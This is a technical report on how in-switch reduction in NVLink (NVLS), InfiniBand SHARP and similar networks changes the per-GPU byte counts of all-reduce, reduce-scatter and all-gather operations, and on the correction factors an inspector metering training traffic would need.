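Each GPU in an eight-GPU H100 server can transfer 450 GB/s over NVLink in each direction. A ring that filled these links would process 450/1.75 = 257 GB of payload per second, and the test would report a bus bandwidth of 450 GB/s. With the links equally full, NVLS would process 450/1.125 = 400 GB per second, and the test would report 400 × 1.75 = 700 GB/s, which is more than the links can carry in either direction.

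Real systems stay below this ceiling, partly because links also carry headers and requests. Jiang and colleagues model a server with eight H200 GPUs, whose NVLink is as fast as the H100's. In their model, each packet holds at most 128 bytes of data, has a 16-byte header, and needs another 16-byte request or acknowledgement. That leaves 360 of the 450 GB/s for data and lowers the NVLS ceiling from 700 to 560 GB/s. In their simulation, the switch they propose comes close to 360 GB/s of payload and is 1.34 times as fast as NVLS for large arrays, which puts NVLS at about 269 GB/s. The NCCL tests would report that as roughly 470 GB/s, above the physical limit of 450, although each GPU would be sending only about 300 GB/s of data. The 470 figure is inferred from the simulation, which came within 2.6% of NCCL's measured speed on real hardware for large arrays.

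*Demystifying NVSHMEM* reports direct measurements from a server with eight B200s. The B200 is the generation after the H100, and its links carry 900 GB/s each way. In the tests, NCCL summed 32-bit numbers, first with a ring and then with NVLS. The payload rates come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated with the formulas above.

| Method | Payload per second | Bus bandwidth | Data each GPU sends per second |
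|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 398 GB | 697 GB/s | 697 GB |
| NVLS | 479 GB | 838 GB/s | 539 GB |

Here the bus bandwidth is below the link speed in both rows, but with NVLS it is 56% higher than the actual traffic on the link, so multiplying 838 GB/s by the running time would overestimate the bytes by 56%. The running time was also not proportional to the bytes moved. NVLS moved 36% fewer bytes than the ring but took only 17% less time for large arrays, because it left more of the link's capacity unused. For a 64 KiB array, where latency matters more than volume, NVLS took 8.8 microseconds and the ring took 24.

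Inside one server, a bus bandwidth above the link speed is good evidence that the switch did the adding. If the GPUs do the adding, bus bandwidth cannot exceed the link speed, even if the switch makes copies. Every copy still has to arrive at some GPU, so each GPU must still receive at least 2(N − 1)/N × M bytes on average. A bus bandwidth below the link speed is no evidence either way, as the B200 results show.

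The inference is weaker between servers. In the same study, NCCL reached 364 GB/s of payload across B200 servers by adding inside each server through NVLS and then joining the servers in a tree. For two servers of eight GPUs, the test multiplies this rate by 1.875 to get a bus bandwidth of 682 GB/s. The network cards of each server can carry only 400 GB/s together, so each server must have sent at most about 1.1 times the array over the network. But this saving comes from combining the eight arrays before anything leaves the server, which GPUs could do without a switch, as in the arrangement that Liu and colleagues describe. The bus-bandwidth convention also inflates results for SHARP. The 190 Gb/s that Graham and colleagues measured on eight InfiniBand servers would appear as a bus bandwidth of 332 Gb/s, although the links carry only 200 Gb/s.

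### From the 2020 design to current hardware

NVLS comes from a research design that Nvidia published two years before the H100, in *An In-Network Architecture for Accelerating Shared-Memory Multiprocessor Collectives* (Klenk and colleagues, 2020). The paper proposes two ways of summing values in the switch, which trade performance against complexity. In the "pull" method, which became NVLS, GPUs request sums and the switch fetches the values. In the "push" method, GPUs send their values without a request. According to Jiang and colleagues, a push switch is harder to build because it sometimes has to move partial sums out to a GPU to avoid a deadlock.

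Klenk and colleagues simulated a 16-GPU system and compared it with an advanced software method. All-reduce was up to twice as fast for large arrays and up to 18 times as fast for small ones, and training networks such as the Transformer was up to 1.4 times as fast. For 16 GPUs, the formulas give byte counts of 1.875M with a ring and 1.0625M with NVLS, a ratio of 1.76. The gain for large arrays is near this ratio. The gain for small arrays is about ten times the ratio, so nearly all of it must come from shorter delays.

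The first two generations of NVSwitch had no arithmetic units for this purpose, and the GPUs did all the adding.

| GPU | NVLink speed, each way | What adds in a large all-reduce | Floating-point formats the switch can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 150 GB/s | GPUs | none |
| A100 | 300 GB/s | GPUs | none |
| H100 | 450 GB/s | GPUs or switch | 16, 32 and 64 bits |
| B200 | 900 GB/s | GPUs or switch | also 8 bits |

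Nvidia's third-generation chip, built for the H100, can perform up to 400 billion 32-bit operations per second and manage up to 128 groups at once. A DGX H100 server has four of these chips. Each GPU links to all four and spreads its traffic over them, so each chip can complete the sums for its share of the addresses across all eight GPUs without a tree of switches. Arithmetic is not a bottleneck for 32-bit numbers, because eight GPUs sending at full speed supply 900 billion of them per second and the four chips can perform 1,600 billion additions per second.

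Finishing each sum in one chip also means that switches don't have to pass wide running totals to one another, as Hoefler and colleagues say they may have to in trees. According to NVIDIA's instruction manual, a program can add 16-bit values with 32-bit intermediate precision. The wider total exists only during the addition, and the links still carry 16 bits per value.

NVIDIA gives a figure of 450 GB/s for reductions on the DGX H100, three times its figure for the A100-based predecessor. The links became 1.5 times as fast, so the switch would have to account for the remaining factor of two. That holds if an all-reduce takes 2M without NVLS and M with it, which are the limits for very large groups. With the exact counts for eight GPUs, the maximum payload rate rises from 300/1.75 = 171 GB/s to 450/1.125 = 400 GB/s, a factor of 2.3 rather than three.

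Later generations have added number formats but kept the same instructions. The manual lists 8-bit floating-point types for multimem.ld_reduce on Blackwell-generation chips, which include the B200. Sending values in such a format would halve M. But programs that compress values to 8 bits usually store a scale factor for each block of values, and each true value is the stored value times that factor. The switch would have to do this multiplication before adding, but it processes each number separately and can't apply the scale factor. Jiang and colleagues find that NVLS still has this limitation on Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. The main programs for serving language models therefore keep their values at 16 bits when they use NVLS.

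Because of this limitation, NVLS can send more bytes than a ring. With eight GPUs, an NVLS all-reduce of 16-bit values sends 2.25 bytes per value. A ring that sends 8-bit values with one scale factor per 64 of them would send about 1.8. GPUs in such a ring have to round the partial sums again at every step, so errors build up. When Jiang and colleagues tested the effect on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 5.472 to only 5.476 with 8-bit values, but to 5.978 with 4-bit values.

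## Sharded training: savings that differ between bytes sent and bytes received

In much large-model training, each accelerator stores only part of the model, and the group uses reduce-scatters and all-gathers instead of all-reduces. A switch can add the data during a reduce-scatter and copy it during an all-gather. Offloading a reduce-scatter to the switch reduces the bytes each accelerator receives but hardly changes the bytes it sends. The opposite is true of an all-gather, so the measured saving depends on which direction a meter counts.

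### How sharding changes the traffic

Plain data-parallel training keeps a copy of both the parameters and the optimizer state on every accelerator. The optimizer state is the data the update rule keeps for each parameter, such as running averages of past gradients. These duplicates fill memory that a larger model could use. *Automatic Cross-Replica Sharding of Weight Update in Data-Parallel Training* (2020) describes a way to split the update among accelerators. A reduce-scatter gives each of the N accelerators 1/N of the summed gradient, each accelerator updates the matching 1/N of the parameters, and an all-gather distributes the results. According to the paper, the theoretical amount of communication is comparable to that of an all-reduce. With a ring it is identical, because a ring all-reduce consists of the same two operations.

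ZeRO-3, the third stage of the ZeRO family of methods published in 2020, also splits the parameters across the accelerators. PyTorch offers this as fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, FSDP2, as the workhorse for training on hundreds to thousands of GPUs.

Suppose eight accelerators train a model of 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, so M is 16 GB and each accelerator stores 2 GB of parameters. In the forward pass, the accelerators all-gather each layer's parameters, compute the layer, and then delete the parameters they don't store. In the backward pass, they all-gather each layer's parameters again, compute the layer's gradient, and reduce-scatter it. Over all the layers, one training step takes two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter of 16 GB each.

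With a ring, each of these operations sends and receives (N − 1)/N × M, or 14 GB. Full sharding saves memory, but the step moves 42 GB each way, 50% more than the 28 GB for a ring all-reduce of the same gradient.

### Counts for the two operations

In an offloaded reduce-scatter, as in the reading phase of an NVLS all-reduce, each accelerator sends its whole array and receives one finished segment. In an offloaded all-gather, as in the broadcasting phase, each accelerator sends its 1/N of the array once and receives the whole array.

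| Operation | Ring, each way | Offloaded, sent | Offloaded, received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce-scatter | (N − 1)/N × M | M | M/N |
| All-gather | (N − 1)/N × M | M/N | M |

The total sent and received in either operation falls from 2(N − 1)/N × M to (1 + 1/N) × M. For eight accelerators and 16 GB, the total falls from 28 GB to 18 GB, and in large groups the reduction approaches one half. Traffic in the busier direction rises slightly, from 14 GB to 16 GB.

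Without compressing the data, no method can move fewer bytes in the busier direction than the ring does. In a reduce-scatter, an accelerator's values for the other N − 1 segments exist nowhere else at the start, so it has to send them. In an all-gather, it has to receive the N − 1 shares it lacks.

For the step with two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter, the counts per accelerator are:

| Operation | Ring, each way | Offloaded, sent | Offloaded, received |
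|---|---|---|---|
| Two all-gathers | 28 GB | 4 GB | 32 GB |
| One reduce-scatter | 14 GB | 16 GB | 2 GB |
| Whole step | 42 GB | 20 GB | 34 GB |

Over the whole step, even the busier direction carries only 34 GB, compared with 42 GB for a ring, because the two kinds of operation put their heaviest loads on opposite directions.

The same imbalance appears at the network cards, with a smaller payload. In the earlier arrangement of 16 servers with eight accelerators each, every card handles an array of M/8, or 2 GB. With a ring, each card sends and receives about 5.6 GB per step. If the InfiniBand switches perform the collectives instead, each card sends 2.25 GB and receives about 4.1 GB.

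### Whether an accelerator's own share crosses its link

The offloaded figures above include each accelerator's own share because, in NVLS as Jiang and colleagues describe it, accelerator A also sends its own values for the segment it will get back and receives a copy of whatever it broadcasts.

A design can also keep each accelerator's own share local. A would then send only the other seven segments and add its own values to the sum it receives. Khalilov and colleagues count this way in their analysis of InfiniBand networks, which gives (N − 1)/N × M in the busier direction of each operation, exactly the ring's figure, and M/N in the other. The example step then comes to 18 GB sent and 30 GB received. The ring's 42 GB stays the same, because no accelerator in a ring sends its own share to itself. The two conventions differ by M/N in the busier direction of each operation, which is 2 GB (12.5%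 of M) here but only 1.4% of M in a group of 72.

### Four meters and four corrections

A meter could count sent bytes, received bytes, their sum, or the larger of the two. An inspector would multiply its reading by a factor that depends on this choice to get ring-equivalent bytes, which are the bytes the same step would have produced with a ring and no offload. The table gives the factor with and without the own share. Its last column shows the size an inspector would infer for an 8-billion-parameter model by wrongly assuming that the accelerators had used a ring.

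| Quantity counted | Ring | Offloaded | Correction factor | Factor without own share | Inferred parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 42 GB | 20 GB | 2.10 | 2.33 | 3.8 billion |
| Received | 42 GB | 34 GB | 1.24 | 1.40 | 6.5 billion |
| Sum | 84 GB | 54 GB | 1.56 | 1.75 | 5.1 billion |
| Larger of the two | 42 GB | 34 GB | 1.24 | 1.40 | 6.5 billion |

The "received" and "larger of the two" counts match here only because the step has two all-gathers for each reduce-scatter and all values take two bytes. In practice, the gradient array is often bigger than the parameter array. The configurations that Wang and colleagues target add gradients as 32-bit numbers but gather parameters as 16-bit ones, and standard FSDP2 converts gradients to 32 bits before the reduce-scatter. In the example, the reduce-scatter would then work on 32 GB and each all-gather still on 16 GB. A ring would move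 56 GB each way. With offload, each accelerator would send and receive 36 GB each way, so the same factor, 1.56, would apply to every kind of meter.

The imbalance can reverse. If the accelerators have enough memory to keep the gathered parameters from the forward pass to the backward pass, they need only one all-gather per step. With 32-bit gradients, each accelerator then sends and receives 42 GB using the ring, but sends 34 GB and receives 20 GB using offload. Offload therefore reduces sent bytes by a factor of 1.24 and received bytes by a factor of 2.10. An inspector would have to know the number formats and how the program manages its memory, as well as what the switch did.

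### Does SHARP halve the traffic?

The common claim that in-network reduction halves traffic is right for an all-reduce in a large group, whether one counts bytes sent, bytes received or both. For the sharded step, it holds only for the sum of the two directions, and only in large groups. As N grows, the ring's count approaches 3M each way, while offload approaches M sent and 2M received, so sent bytes fall by two thirds and received bytes by one third. With eight accelerators, sent bytes fall by 52%, which is close to half only because of the group size.

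Lu (2026), in *In-Network Collectives*, claims nearly the opposite, that the switch lowers the byte count only for all-reduce and leaves the count per accelerator unchanged for reduce-scatter and all-gather. Lu's own diagram of a reduce-scatter contradicts this, since each accelerator sends M to the switch and receives M/N, far less than a ring would deliver. The claim is correct for the busier direction, which determines how long a large transfer takes. A ring keeps both directions of the link full, while offload greatly reduces traffic in only one of them.

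In Lu's model of 512 accelerators on one hypothetical switch, the switch saves little time on a reduce-scatter or an all-gather. For a 16 MB array, either operation takes 22.2 microseconds with the best software method and 18.7 with the switch, and the whole difference comes from fewer start-up delays. An all-reduce of the same array drops from 45 microseconds to 18.8.

On 188 servers, Khalilov and colleagues found that multicast and ring all-gathers reached the same throughput with shares of 128 to 256 KiB, a size they describe as typical for FSDP. Port counters on the same system recorded less traffic with multicast, which an operator who looked only at the all-gather's speed would have missed.

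### Running both operations at once

The emptied direction becomes useful when a reduce-scatter and an all-gather run at the same time. During the backward pass, accelerators can reduce-scatter one layer's gradient while gathering the parameters of the next layer they need. Without offload, the two ring collectives share both directions of the link, so each gets half the bandwidth. With offload, the reduce-scatter mostly sends and the all-gather mostly receives.

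Khalilov and colleagues derive the gain. Under their convention, the pair of rings sends 2(N − 1)/N × M per accelerator. The offloaded pair sends (N − 1)/N × M for the reduce-scatter and M/N for the all-gather, which is M altogether, and receives the same amount. The speedup is the ratio of the two:

S = 2(N − 1)/N = 2 − 2/N.

The ratio is 1.75 for eight accelerators and 1.998 for 1,024. If each accelerator's own share also crosses the link, as it does with NVLS, the ratio for eight is 14/9, or 1.56. The derivation assumes a network without internal bottlenecks and arrays large enough that start-up delays don't matter. The result is calculated, because the experiments on the 188 servers covered all-gather and broadcast without a reduce-scatter running alongside them.

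A full training step would gain less, because the forward pass has no reduce-scatters to overlap with its all-gathers. In the example that excludes each accelerator's own share, the forward pass takes the time needed to move 14 GB across the link, with or without offload. Offload reduces the backward pass from the time for 28 GB to the time for 16 GB, and the total from 42 GB to 30 GB. Communication therefore becomes 1.4 times as fast, with a limit of 1.5 for large groups. The whole job speeds up only to the extent that its accelerators were waiting for data.

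In release notes for its SHARP software, NVIDIA lists a beta all-gather that uses InfiniBand multicast and runs concurrently with a SHARP reduce-scatter. NVIDIA promises "significant throughput gains" over running the two operations in sequence but gives no figures. Under NCCL, an operator turns on the overlap with an environment variable, according to NVIDIA's guide to its HPC-X toolkit.

### What NCCL offloads now

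NCCL has supported offloaded reduce-scatter and all-gather for several versions, under certain conditions. One of NCCL's faster ways to use InfiniBand SHARP requires the program to register its buffers with NCCL in advance. Version 2.24 extended this method to servers that run several processes. It covers all-reduce, all-gather and reduce-scatter, and NVIDIA listed FSDP among the workloads that benefit. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.27.3* added support for combining NVLS inside servers with SHARP between them for all-gather and reduce-scatter, again with registered buffers. *NCCL Release 2.31.2* adds another method for both operations, which uses NVLS inside each server and a tree algorithm between servers. It is off by default, and NVIDIA warns in the release notes of slowdowns on H100 systems.

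Development is moving towards greater use of the switch. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) reports that NCCL is gradually replacing its older collective operations with versions built on symmetric memory, which lets GPUs access one another's buffers directly. These versions can also use the switch's multicast and reduction where the hardware has them, but direct access makes it easy to bypass those functions. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes a system for training trillion-parameter models that sends gradients through an NVLS reduce-scatter, which adds them in 32-bit precision inside the switch. Without it, each GPU would need a separate receive buffer for every peer and would have to do the adding itself. For all-gathers, the system lets NCCL use either NVLS or direct memory access (copies by dedicated hardware).

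He, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain such copies in detail in *Zero-SM NCCL*. Each GPU has copy engines, which move data over NVLink without occupying its processors. In their all-gather, a GPU's copy engines write its share separately into every other GPU's buffer. Each GPU therefore sends (N − 1)/N × M, as much as in a ring, and the switch saves nothing. Copy engines can't add, so this mode doesn't support reduce-scatter.

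Engineers accept the extra bytes because the processors are scarcer than bandwidth. On a server with eight B200s, He and colleagues ran a 144 MiB all-gather alongside matrix multiplications. The all-gather slowed them by about 33% with NCCL's older ring, 6% with a multicast method that runs on the processors, and 3.9% with copy engines. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.30.7* extended the copy-engine all-gather to groups that span several servers, for programs that request it.

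Wang and colleagues divide the work the other way round. Their all-gather uses the switch, with copy engines writing each share once to a multicast address. But in their reduce-scatter, GPUs in the same server push unsummed gradients to one another and do the adding themselves, and NVSwitch adds only the partial sums that come from different servers. One reason is that NVLS returns sums of 16-bit values rounded to 16 bits, which could lose small contributions once many servers' results are added. Another is that reads by the switch slowed other memory-bound work 2.2 to 4 times as much per byte as incoming writes did. On 64 GPUs, the system cut step time by up to 27.1% compared with standard FSDP2. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer copies within each GPU's memory and less competition for its processors.

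A single job can therefore offload one operation and not the other. For the example step with 16-bit values on eight accelerators, the possible combinations give these counts:

| Reduce-scatter | All-gathers | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Ring | 42 GB | 42 GB |
| Added in the switch | Copied by the switch | 20 GB | 34 GB |
| Added in the switch | Separate copy to each peer | 44 GB | 30 GB |
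| Ring | Copied by the switch | 18 GB | 46 GB |

In both mixed cases, the busier direction carries more bytes than it would with rings alone, even though the switch does part of the work. A meter that recorded only the larger of the two counts would therefore show no saving.

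## Which networks and jobs reduce in the switch

NCCL selects for each operation whether a switch does the adding, so two all-reduces in the same training step can be handled differently. Correcting a byte count therefore requires knowing which method NCCL used as well as what the hardware supports. Nvidia's NVLS is on by default wherever NCCL finds suitable GPUs and NVLink switches, but SHARP on Nvidia's InfiniBand switches stays off until someone enables it.

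### How NCCL chooses an algorithm

Before each operation, NCCL estimates how long each available method would take and picks the one with the lowest estimate. NVIDIA's *Understanding NCCL tuning to accelerate GPU to GPU communication* lists the inputs: the operation, the message size, the group size, the link layout, whether the program has registered its buffers, and how many operations it has grouped together. Because NCCL chooses by estimated time, it can pick a method that moves more bytes than another.

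NCCL's main methods differ in which hardware does the adding inside a server and between servers. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes them for version 2.19. Methods in which the network does some of the adding, as with SHARP, are called CollNet in NCCL. The byte counts below are calculated averages for an all-reduce over 16 servers with eight GPUs each.

| Method | Adds inside a server | Adds between servers | Each GPU sends over NVLink | Each network card sends |
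|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | GPUs | GPUs | 1.74M | 0.25M |
| Tree | GPUs | GPUs | 1.75M | 0.23M |
| CollNet | GPUs | InfiniBand switches | 1.75M | 0.125M |
| NVLS Tree | NVSwitch | GPUs | 1.125M | 0.23M |
| NVLS with SHARP | NVSwitch | InfiniBand switches | 1.125M | 0.125M |

Reduction in NVSwitch changes only the NVLink byte count, and reduction in InfiniBand switches changes only the network card's count, so a meter on one link cannot detect offload on the other.

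Ring is the only method in version 2.19 that works for every collective operation. Tree, CollNet and NVLS Tree handle only all-reduces, while NVLS also handles reduce-scatters and all-gathers.

NCCL also chooses a protocol, which determines how the receiver detects that data has arrived and affects the byte count. The Simple protocol sends plain data in large chunks. The low-latency protocol, LL, attaches a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data, which doubles the bytes on the link. LL128 uses 8 of every 128 bytes for a flag, which adds about 7%. In NCCL 2.19, the switch-based methods work only with Simple.

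In NVIDIA's worked example of 32 GPUs on four servers, the fastest method for an all-reduce changes three times as the array grows:

| Array size | Fastest method | Bytes on the link per byte of data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 98 KB | Tree with LL | 2.00 |
| 98 KB to 12.6 MB | Tree with LL128 | 1.07 |
| 12.6 to 101 MB | Ring with LL128 | 1.07 |
| Above 101 MB | Ring with Simple | 1.00 |

On that cluster, flags would add 7% to the bytes sent in the 50 MB all-reduces of tensor parallelism and nothing to those in the 256 MB gradient all-reduce. GPUs do the adding in every row. LL doubles the bytes only for small arrays, so it has little effect on training totals, but even without offload, a byte count can differ from the ring formula because of it.

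A cluster's administrator or a cloud provider can override these choices with a tuner plugin, a small program that replaces NCCL's estimates with its own. NVIDIA notes that the plugin works without any change to the user's program. Users can also restrict which methods NCCL may choose from. The example in NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* allows ring and CollNet for most operations, tree and CollNet for all-reduces, and only ring for broadcasts. The same training program can therefore produce different byte counts on two clusters with identical hardware.

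### What makes NCCL fall back

NVLS mainly requires hardware of the H100's generation or later. NVIDIA says in its guide to GB200 systems that NVLS is on by default where the hardware supports it. An operator might turn it off to save GPU memory, or to simplify the system and remove a possible point of failure.

In rack-sized systems, NVLink also has to work between servers. NVIDIA's *Performance and tuning* says that if NCCL isn't using this connection and nobody has disabled it, the service that manages shared memory across the rack may be faulty. NCCL can send the traffic over InfiniBand or Ethernet instead. The bytes then pass through the GPUs' network cards rather than their NVLink ports, so an inspector who meters only one of these would see traffic appear or vanish even though the training run hadn't changed.

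SHARP has more conditions. The cluster needs InfiniBand switches that support it and a running Aggregation Manager. Each process has to load a plugin that replaces NCCL's own network code, and the user has to change a setting from its default of 0. NCCL then uses CollNet only for groups that span at least two servers, unless the user changes that threshold. NVIDIA also describes a setting that lets an application enable SHARP selectively by group size. If a condition isn't met, the job normally continues with ordinary transfers, and the only sign may be a line in a log.

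Switch reduction also depends on how servers are wired to the switches. NCCL opens one stream of data for switch reduction per network card in a server, while NVIDIA's *NCCL-RDMA-SHARP Plugins* gives a limit of two such streams on its switches. If all the cards in an eight-card server were connected to the same leaf switch, their eight streams would compete. NVIDIA therefore requires a "rail" layout, in which the first card of every server connects to one leaf switch, the second card to another, and so on. Each leaf switch then handles one stream.

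Even a tiny cluster can run short of switch resources. In a 2024 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Error When Running nccl-tests with multi-GPUs per node using SHARP*, a user reports that SHARP worked on two servers with one GPU each but failed with a "No resource" error when each server used several. The user suspected that NCCL was trying to start a second SHARP job. Setting up more trees doesn't help on the older Quantum switches because each switch is limited to one active tree, although NVIDIA's *General Information* lists a maximum of 63 streaming trees per network.

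The data type seldom prevents offload in training. According to NVIDIA, SHARP's library accepts 16-, 32- and 64-bit integers and floating-point numbers, the 16-bit format bfloat16, and 8-bit integers. NVIDIA limited the first version of NCCL's symmetric-memory operations, which can also use NVLS, to sums of floating-point numbers of up to 32 bits, so a program that needed the maximum of several arrays had to use an older method. Gradients in 16 or 32 bits meet both sets of conditions. The main exception is 8-bit data with scale factors, which NVLS cannot add correctly.

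### What is known about large clusters

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out large GPU clusters, gives the clearest public statement of an operator's default. Its *NCCL configuration reference*, last modified in September 2026, says that SHARP is not enabled by default on its networks. CoreWeave's standard software images include the necessary plugin, but customers must ask the company to enable SHARP and then change the NCCL setting themselves. Yet CoreWeave's *About HPC interconnect* calls the same InfiniBand design "fully SHARP compliant". An inspector who finds SHARP-capable switches in a data centre therefore learns only that offload is possible.

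CoreWeave's clusters of GB300s, a recent Nvidia system, use Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet line for AI. SHARP isn't available on these clusters. Nvidia supplies a different plugin, which accelerates collective operations in the network cards. This shouldn't reduce the number of bytes leaving a server, because the cards are endpoints and the lower bound for endpoints still applies to traffic between them. The GPUs can still use NVLS for groups within one NVLink network.

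The 2024 survey on training infrastructure, by contrast, reports that many training clusters use SHARP. Both can be true, since a large customer can have SHARP enabled and developers that run their own clusters set their own defaults. CoreWeave's documentation is more recent and specific, but it covers only one company.

Operators of large clusters have a reason to enable SHARP. NVIDIA's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27* explains that large-scale training now favours reduce-scatters and all-gathers over all-reduces, because they overlap better with computation. With a ring, these operations can occupy 16 or more of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors. Combining NVLS with SHARP lowers that to six or fewer. NVIDIA expects the benefit at 1,000 GPUs and above, which includes the training runs of most interest to a regulator. It is unclear how many of the largest runs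 use SHARP. To find out, a regulator would need settings and logs that the operator controls.

CoreWeave also publishes benchmark jobs in pairs, one with SHARP and one without, and advises customers to keep the image, servers, placement and message sizes identical when comparing them. Reading the port counters during both jobs would provide the missing measurement of SHARP's effect on byte counts.

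### Operations that gain nothing

A switch can save bytes by adding several arrays into one or by copying one array to several places. It can do neither in an all-to-all exchange, because every member sends different data to every other member. Each accelerator therefore has to send (N − 1)/N of its array regardless of the switch. With eight accelerators and 256 MB each, that is 224 MB in each direction. SHARP's library has no all-to-all operation. Programs used to build one from NCCL's separate send and receive calls, as Hu and colleagues describe. NCCL 2.28 added a dedicated call, but the advantage NVIDIA describes is a lighter load on the GPU's processors, because copy engines can move the data.

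All-to-all exchanges are common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many alternative sub-networks, called experts. Developers usually spread the experts over many accelerators, so one exchange carries each token's data to its experts and a second brings the results back. If these exchanges account for half of a job's bytes, halving all the other traffic reduces the total by only a quarter, and doubling the whole count to correct for in-network reduction would be far too large a correction. In-network reduction doesn't reduce the bytes in pipeline parallelism's point-to-point transfers either.

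However, the exchange in a mixture-of-experts model isn't always a pure all-to-all. If a token goes to eight experts on eight other accelerators, its accelerator sends eight identical copies and later receives eight results, which it adds with different weights. A suitable switch could make the copies and add the results, provided the experts' accelerators applied the weights first. If the work is spread evenly, an accelerator without offload sends 16 vectors for each of its own tokens, eight to the experts and eight as results for other accelerators' tokens. With offload, it would send nine and receive nine, instead of 16 each way. Jiang and colleagues mention a design called DySHARP that extends NVLS in this direction. If such a design reached the market, byte counts for mixture-of-experts traffic would need their own correction, which would depend on the number of experts per token.

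### Offload during inference

Inference jobs also use in-switch reduction, so its presence doesn't show that a job is training. Developers run trained models with tensor parallelism to fit a large model into memory and to get answers faster, and this normally takes two all-reduces per layer. When Jiang and colleagues profiled models on a server with eight H200s, all-reduces with NVLS took up to 49% of the time for prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, and up to 19% of the time for decoding, in which it produces its answer one token at a time. These figures are for small batches, which leave too little computation to overlap with the communication.

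Prefill can move as much data as training. With 16-bit values, each all-reduce during prefill works on 2bsh bytes, where b is the number of prompts in the batch, s is their length in tokens, and h is the number of values that represent each token. For LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model with 80 layers and h = 8,192, a batch of 32 prompts of 1,024 tokens each gives 537 MB per all-reduce, about twice the size of the 256 MB gradient array in the earlier example. The 160 all-reduces of one prefill add up to 86 GB, so each of eight GPUs sends about 97 GB with NVLS. In a single NVLS all-reduce of the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model, each GPU would send 18 GB.

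During decoding, s drops out of the formula because each step adds only one token per prompt. Each all-reduce for the same batch is then 0.5 MB, but the server repeats all 160 at every step. Many small reductions at a steady rate, mixed with occasional large ones, would suggest inference rather than training, but a total byte count does not show this pattern.

Reduction between servers is better evidence of training. Jiang and colleagues note that inference usually keeps tensor parallelism within 4 or 8 GPUs, and that operators generally prefer pipeline or data parallelism when a model extends over several layers of the network. Data parallelism needs no all-reduce in inference, because there are no gradients to add. Large SHARP reductions across hundreds of servers therefore suggest training but don't prove it, since scientific simulations also use SHARP. NVIDIA cites tests on Frontera,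 a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, where SHARP made all-reduces five times as fast.

### Other networks

*From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (Ericson, 2026) traces combining data in the network to 1980s machines whose switches merged requests to add to the same memory location. The circuits took too much chip area and slowed ordinary traffic, so manufacturers turned to simpler switches. IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers revived in-network combining in 2004 with a separate tree network for reductions. The approach suits training better than it suited the 1980s machines, because the delay in the switch is small compared with the time it takes to transfer a large array.

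Current networks vary widely:

| Network | Adding in the switch |
|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 generation or later | Yes, on by default in NCCL |
| InfiniBand with Nvidia's Quantum switches | Yes, off by default in NCCL |
| Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet | No SHARP; network cards accelerate collectives |
| UALink 2.0 | Defined in the standard |
| HPE Slingshot | Arithmetic engines, for operations on remote memory |
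| Google's TPU torus | No central switch |

UALink is an open standard for connecting accelerators within a rack, as NVLink does for Nvidia's. Version 2.0 defines in-network computing, with adding units at each port of the switches in the first layer of the network only. Jiang and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify the hardware in detail, so byte counts could differ between manufacturers. The standard also doesn't define sums of 8-bit data with scale factors.

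Ethernet switches can, in principle, also perform the reduction. Liu and colleagues showed with NetReduce that an Ethernet switch could sum gradients, and Flare proposed a switch that users could program for other number formats and operations. In 2025, Broadcom announced the Tomahawk Ultra, an Ethernet switch chip with built-in collective operations. An inspector therefore can't infer that the endpoints did the adding just because the network is Ethernet, and would need to know the switch model.

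HPE's Slingshot network, used in the Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers, also has arithmetic engines in its switches. According to Ericson, these engines accelerate operations in which one processor updates another's memory directly. This differs from summing a gradient array across a whole group.

Google's TPU accelerators connect directly to their neighbours in a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. With no central switch to add the data, the chips add it themselves, and the lower bound of 2(N − 1)/N × M applies to the total across all of a chip's links. Those links can also carry bytes that the chip neither produced nor needed, because chips in a torus pass on data meant for others. Jiang and colleagues describe EQuARX, a system that reduces link bytes without a switch by compressing the data in ring all-reduces on TPUs.

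### A switch that runs the whole all-reduce

The present correction may not last, even for NVLink. Jiang and colleagues propose a design called SCIN, in which the switch carries out the whole all-reduce and the GPUs only signal that they are ready and wait for the result. A processor inside the switch reads the values from every GPU, adds them and writes the sum directly to all the GPUs, which removes the extra M/N of NVLS.

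SCIN can also add 8-bit data correctly, because the switch fetches the scale factors along with the values. It multiplies each value by its factor, adds the results, and converts the sum back to 8 bits with new factors. With one 2-byte factor for every 64 values, 128 bytes of 16-bit data shrink to 66, a compression ratio of 1.94. The loss of accuracy is very small. In the LLaMA-2-7B test, perplexity was 5.475 with 8-bit values and 5.67 with 4-bit values, compared with 5.98 for the ring.

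For eight GPUs, with M as the size of the array in 16-bit format, the counts and the factors that would convert them to a 16-bit ring are:

| Method | Each GPU sends and receives | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, 16-bit | 1.75M | 1.00 |
| Ring, 8-bit with scale factors | 0.90M | 1.94 |
| NVLS, 16-bit | 1.125M | 1.56 |
| SCIN, 16-bit | M | 1.75 |
| SCIN, 8-bit with scale factors | 0.52M | 3.39 |

If a regulator wrote the NVLS factor of 1.56 into a rule, applying it to 8-bit traffic from a SCIN switch would give 0.80M instead of the correct 1.75M. Part of that error comes from the number format, which would mislead an inspector even without a switch, and the rest comes from SCIN's new way of adding. A constant also fails when the group size changes, since for four GPUs the NVLS factor is 1.2 and the SCIN factor is 1.5.

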